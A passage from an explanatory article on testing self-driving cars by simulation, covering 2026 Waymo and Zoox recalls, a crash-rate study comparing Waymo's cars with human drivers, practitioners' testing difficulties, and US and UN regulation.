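$$\Box\,\big(\text{bus signals on} \Rightarrow \text{car not passing the bus}\big).$$

Even this short rule needs an exception for a car that is already alongside the bus when the lights start to flash. Sensor errors probably matter less in this case. The cars were already stopping for the bus, so a simulation with perfect sensors might have revealed the fault if it had run the new prediction software.

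The fault came with an update, so running the same bus scenarios on the old and new software should have exposed it. Lee and colleagues' version of adaptive stress testing makes this kind of comparison, as does CoCoMagic, a 2025 method by Yousefizadeh and co-authors that Song and colleagues include in their review. CoCoMagic searches for realistic scenarios in which two versions of a driving system differ most in how they break the rules, and practitioners thought it could help them check updates. But with either method, someone would still have had to include school buses in the test scenarios.

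Violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

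To reproduce this event, a simulation would need a remote human who sometimes gives the wrong answer. That person helps decide when the car moves, but a test of the controller alone leaves them out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the late-2025 update had failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

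### Driving into flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

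The car was probably able to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² from 40 mph takes 40 metres. But with no vehicle ahead, time to collision (TTC) is infinite, so a test that scored safety by TTC would rate this drive as perfectly safe.

A flood scenario would need to specify at least the depth of the water, the length of the flooded stretch and the speed of the current. The simulator would also have to model how water lifts a car and reduces its grip, whereas the cruise-control simulator gives every car the same brakes on every road.

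The sensor model is harder to build. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, so a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look the same. If they do, the controller has to treat them the same way, and it will either stop at some harmless puddles or drive into some floods. The rule therefore has to say how much caution is enough. Let $r$ be the probability that water with this appearance is too deep, $C_{\text{flood}}$ the harm from entering deep water and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the harm from an unnecessary stop. Stopping is the better choice when

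$$r\,C_{\text{flood}} > C_{\text{stop}}.$$

If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever $r$ is above 0.1%, but a search algorithm can't determine that ratio.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. In the average above, this lowers $P(z)$, the chance of meeting a flood, but doesn't change $p(z)$. If the restrictions kept cars away from nine floods in ten, the failure probability in the earlier example would drop from 50 to 5 in a million, although the controller would still fail in half of the floods it met. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

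### Roadworks, smoke and hand signals

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

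Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, a California ban took its cars off freeways again. The Straits Times reports that Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes, and that the remedy was not yet ready.

As with the school buses, a reasonable aim (avoiding hazards, or letting a bus through) may have overridden a more important one. Testing each condition separately can miss such conflicts. A list of 20 conditions contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination can occur at many speeds and distances.

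A test scenario can also include the right hazard but rest on an unnoticed assumption. On 20 June 2026, a driverless car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under a remote operator's guidance. Emergency responders put out traffic cones only afterwards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A test designer who always puts cones around an emergency scene would not have created this case. Zoox found no other event like it and updated all 105 of its affected cars by 15 July.

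Human gestures are even harder to turn into numbers. Waymo's second November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A test would need to specify the gesture, its timing, the obstruction, and how long an instruction remains valid once the person who gave it is out of sight.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. In the accompanying letter, NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

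Road incidents can give a rough idea of how much is still missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of incidents}}.$$

If a fleet has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, about 15% of future incidents should be of a kind that nobody has seen. The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and driving conditions stay the same. If seven cars running the same software enter construction zones on the same day, those events should count as closer to one incident than to seven. A company that expands to a new city or starts driving on freeways should expect more new kinds of incident than its past record suggests.

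### The crash record

Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in about 50 million miles the driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives a rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

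| Crashes compared | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall result. With 64 independent crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

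The count of 64 depends on judgement. Companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and counted it if, for example, an airbag had gone off, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 22% of all companies' 736 public-road crashes with the automation switched on to be reportable. The result would hold unless they had missed more than two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes. Underreporting by human drivers, if anything, makes the human rate too low.

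The figures have more serious limits. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate the same rate for Zoox. Fifty million miles is also far too few to compare death rates, based on Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the vehicles they studied, and think reading every report by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

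The data end in 2024, before the school-bus, flood and construction-zone incidents. Even a later study would not count the school-bus violations covered by the recall, because none of them caused a collision. A fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers can still repeatedly break a rule that protects children, and those violations appear in a list of recalls rather than in the crash rate.

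Waymo has described using rewards and penalties in training, but there is no public evidence that its cars or Zoox's are driven end to end by a controller trained with reinforcement learning, or that either company tested such a controller with the search and estimation algorithms described here. The good crash record and the recalls are therefore weak evidence about whether black-box verification works for these controllers.

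### What practitioners find difficult

Song and colleagues presented 17 published testing methods to 21 practitioners at an established car manufacturer, who described similar gaps. They had seen the perception system partly or completely miss a pedestrian whose clothing blended into the background. Clothing colour is easy to simulate, but someone has to think of it, and the cruise-control list has no entry for it.

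Adding every such detail also adds dimensions, and the practitioners already considered the number of dimensions the main limitation of rare-event estimation. One method they rated highly, EpiTESTER, temporarily fixes the parameters that a neural network scores as less important and searches over the rest. This reduces the number of runs, but a parameter that matters only in combination with another might be fixed when that combination needs testing. For example, cones around a fire may matter little on a clear day but a great deal in thick smoke.

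The parameters also depend on one another. Suppose heavy rain and standing water each occur in 1% of drives. They would occur together in one drive in 10,000 if they were independent, but in one in 100 if standing water appeared only in heavy rain. A 2023 system called SAFR-AV learns such joint distributions from recorded driving. Practitioners found it highly relevant to their work but warned that a statistical model would have to capture complex correlations.

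Many of the company's scenarios are recordings, which its tools can't yet freely search or modify, so an algorithm that needs to move a car by two metres may be unable to. Practitioners also doubted methods that maximise rule violations without keeping the traffic plausible. Among the open questions rated for the same review, the credibility of simulators scored 4.2 out of 5, and reusing safety evidence after software updates scored 3.8.

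Song and colleagues conclude that nobody has settled how much coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, or how it relates to safety. Their evidence comes from one company, but the recalls suggest that other companies face the same questions.

### What regulators accept as evidence

The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving. The Department of Transportation's agenda of 7 July 2026 lists one at the "pre-rule" stage, according to the law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess these vehicles, and expects eventually to define driving skills that it can check through "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Several other items only adapt existing rules to driverless vehicles, for example by reconsidering the sun visor requirement. NHTSA has also withdrawn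 a January 2025 proposal for a federal programme to evaluate automated vehicles.

Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA wants to finish its competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley considers this timing uncertain because even a proposed rule is far off.

The agenda text is unclear on whether simulated tests will count. Simulation would help meet the demand for repeatability because a simulator can replay a scenario exactly, which is hard to do on a track. Adaptive search meets that demand less well because it gives each controller a different set of scenarios. If NHTSA published one set, it would treat all manufacturers alike, but they could overfit their controllers to it. It might be better to draw new scenarios for each test from a fixed distribution.

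On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

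*ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists virtual, track and real-world testing. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the draft guidance on how to show that a simulation is credible adds no new obligations.

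Under this approach, a manufacturer could submit an estimated failure probability, the scenarios in which its controller failed and a comparison of the simulator with track tests. None of these would be enough alone. The assessor would also have to ask why the list of variables is long enough, a question on which Song and colleagues found almost no research. Monitoring after deployment partly helps, because it can reveal conditions that nobody listed. In the school-bus case, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, but the fix was not on every car until eight weeks later.

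The UN package has two parts: a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation that others, including the US, would have to write into their own law. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters and gives late July 2026 as the expected start date. The EU had already adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted, these rules require physical tests and accept simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible.
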